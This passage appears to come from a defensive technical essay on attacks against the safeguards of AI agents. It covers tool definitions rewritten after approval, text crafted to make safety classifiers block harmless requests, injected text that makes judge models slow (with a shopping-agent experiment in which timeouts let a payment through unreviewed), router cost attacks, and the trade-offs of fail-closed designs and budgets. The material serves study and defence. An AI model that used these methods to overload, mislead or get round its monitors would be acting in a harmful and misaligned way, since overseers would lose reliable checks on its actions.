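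*DynaTrust* (2026) makes trust rise slowly and fall sharply, so one confirmed malicious action can remove most of the trust placed in an agent. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) argues that accumulated violations will expose an agent that turns hostile. Both approaches, like Nipu and colleagues' trust scores, react only after the agent has misbehaved. A sharp fall in trust also makes it easier for an attacker to discredit an honest agent by forging a few violations.

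Tools can also change after a user approves them. *ETDI* (2025) explains that applications typically don't recheck a tool's full definition after approval. *MCP-38* (March 2026) reports that MCP applications also didn't alert users when a definition changed. Storing a digital fingerprint of the approved definition would reveal a rewritten description, but not new code behind an unchanged description, which *MCP-38* lists as another form of the attack.

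### Causing false alarms

An attacker can make a service unusable by causing its safety classifier to block harmless requests. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) added about 30 characters of seemingly safe text to ordinary requests, including maths and programming questions. Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, then blocked over 97% of them.

That result is close to a worst case, because the simulated attacker knew the classifier's internal parameters and could edit the template that the user's software adds to every request. The test also used single requests to a 2024 classifier, so it doesn't measure how easily a web page could trigger alarms in a current agent. The injection tests of Claude Code don't measure this either, because they counted irreversible harm rather than interrupted work.

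False alarms can also push a system into a weaker mode. Three in a row would return Claude Code to manual approval, where a tired person might decide the next action. Claude Code makes false alarms harder for an attacker to cause by withholding tool results from its classifier. This risk follows from the design, and Anthropic's tester study didn't measure it.

### Making checks slow or expensive

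A model judge can also fail by taking too long. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed that text placed in web pages, files and messages can cause judges to write very long analyses. Text developed against one open model made the output of eight other models 13 to 63 times longer.

In one experiment, a judge reviewed every action of an agent that was doing ten shopping tasks. The attack raised the average time per step from 1.28 to 35.28 seconds. Zhou and colleagues then limited each check to 30 seconds and compared two rules for what happens when time runs out:

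| Setup | Tasks completed | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Attack, with actions allowed after a timeout | 6 of 10 | 17 |
| Attack, with actions blocked after a timeout | 3 of 10 | 34 |

With only ten tasks, a difference of one or two completed tasks is weak evidence. The effects on safety are clearer. The agent submitted a payment without any review when timeouts allowed actions, and 34 of its 55 actions never ran when timeouts blocked them.

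One poisoned document can delay other agents that share the same judge. In one test, a single agent occupied the judge for more than 12 minutes, and the others waited about two minutes. Zhou and colleagues report that more capable judges can take longer, but their web results are mixed. The attack slowed GPT-4o-mini by a factor of about 28 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by a factor of about 7.

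Attackers can run up costs in model routers too, by making easy requests look difficult. In *RerouteGuard* (2026), such attacks succeeded close to 90% of the time on two of the four routers tested when the attacker had partial knowledge of the system. *Forced Deferral* (2026) found a similar weakness in systems that consult a stronger model when a weaker one has low confidence. Users have little reason to complain, because the stronger model usually gives better answers.

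*Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) suggests looking for users whose requests reach the expensive model unusually often. This could identify a user who wants better answers for free, but not an attacker who plants text in a document that many users' agents read.

### What the defences cost

The harness should detect failures itself wherever it can, rather than rely on a tool's description of the problem. For example, it can observe a broken connection directly. If a tool claims that another has replaced it, the harness should allow the switch only if the new tool is on an approved list. Someone has to keep that list up to date, and asking users to approve every change to every tool would bring back approval fatigue. Digital signatures can confirm who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but they don't show that the message is true, so a hostile server can still sign a false error.

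A second defence applies the rule for widening permissions to every safeguard, so that untrusted evidence can tighten a safeguard but never loosen it. An attacker who disables a scanner could then delay an upload but not get it through unscanned. The rule also has to cover indirect loosening, such as a handover to a less careful reviewer.

Stricter checks reduce the useful work an agent completes. In MCP Security Bench, adding a trained classifier lowered the average attack success rate from 40.35% to 28.69%, but also lowered the share of tasks completed from 56.50% to 48.91%. If the system can only tighten its checks, these losses can accumulate until the agent can do very little. The system therefore needs a trusted way to return to normal, such as a successful test request sent by the harness or a decision by an administrator.

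Budgets limit how much time and money an attacker can waste. A limit on each check isn't enough, because the 34 timeouts in the shopping test would still add up to 17 minutes at 30 seconds each. A budget for each source would let the system stop reading a website after its pages had caused two or three timeouts. A classifier trained to give short verdicts also uses a more predictable amount of time and money than a judge that writes an analysis. Any limit will sometimes cut off a check on a legitimate document that is long or complicated.

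When a budget runs out, the system should fail closed for irreversible actions, so that a payment waits if its check doesn't finish. For reading or searching, it can fall back on a quick deterministic gate. This delays payments and uploads, some of them harmless.

### Can an attacker halt the system instead?

If untrusted evidence can tighten safeguards, an attacker can send alarming evidence and stop legitimate work. Zhou and colleagues conclude from the shopping test that the attacker wins whichever rule the defender chooses. The attacker achieves something either way, but a delayed payment usually does less damage than an unauthorised one.

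In the earlier upload example, a wrong upload costs $5,000 and holding a correct one costs $200. Holding uploads therefore costs less than letting them through unless it causes more than 25 unnecessary holds for every wrong upload it prevents. An attacker who can send documents freely could exceed that number, so the system also has to limit how many uploads each alarm can affect.

An alarm about one document should restrict only the actions that depend on it. If a hundred uploads each depend on a different document and one document is poisoned, suspending all uploads delays a hundred of them, while the narrower response delays one. The narrower response requires a reliable record of which sources influenced each action. A judge shared by several agents also needs to reserve time for each of them. An attacker could still cause widespread delays, but only by planting a false signal in each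 of many sources.

In the shopping test, the same timeout rule applied to every action. A better system could have let the agent keep browsing under simple checks and held only the payment. The shop's owner could still prevent a purchase, but any shop can do that by refusing the order. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this design, so its practical benefit is unknown.

Holding an action is the wrong response if the delay could cause serious harm. In that case, the system needs a backup that doesn't depend on the disputed signal. An attacker may also halt the work hoping that someone will hurriedly override the block. Anyone considering an override should therefore confirm the specific action and any missing obligation through a channel separate from the message that triggered the alarm.
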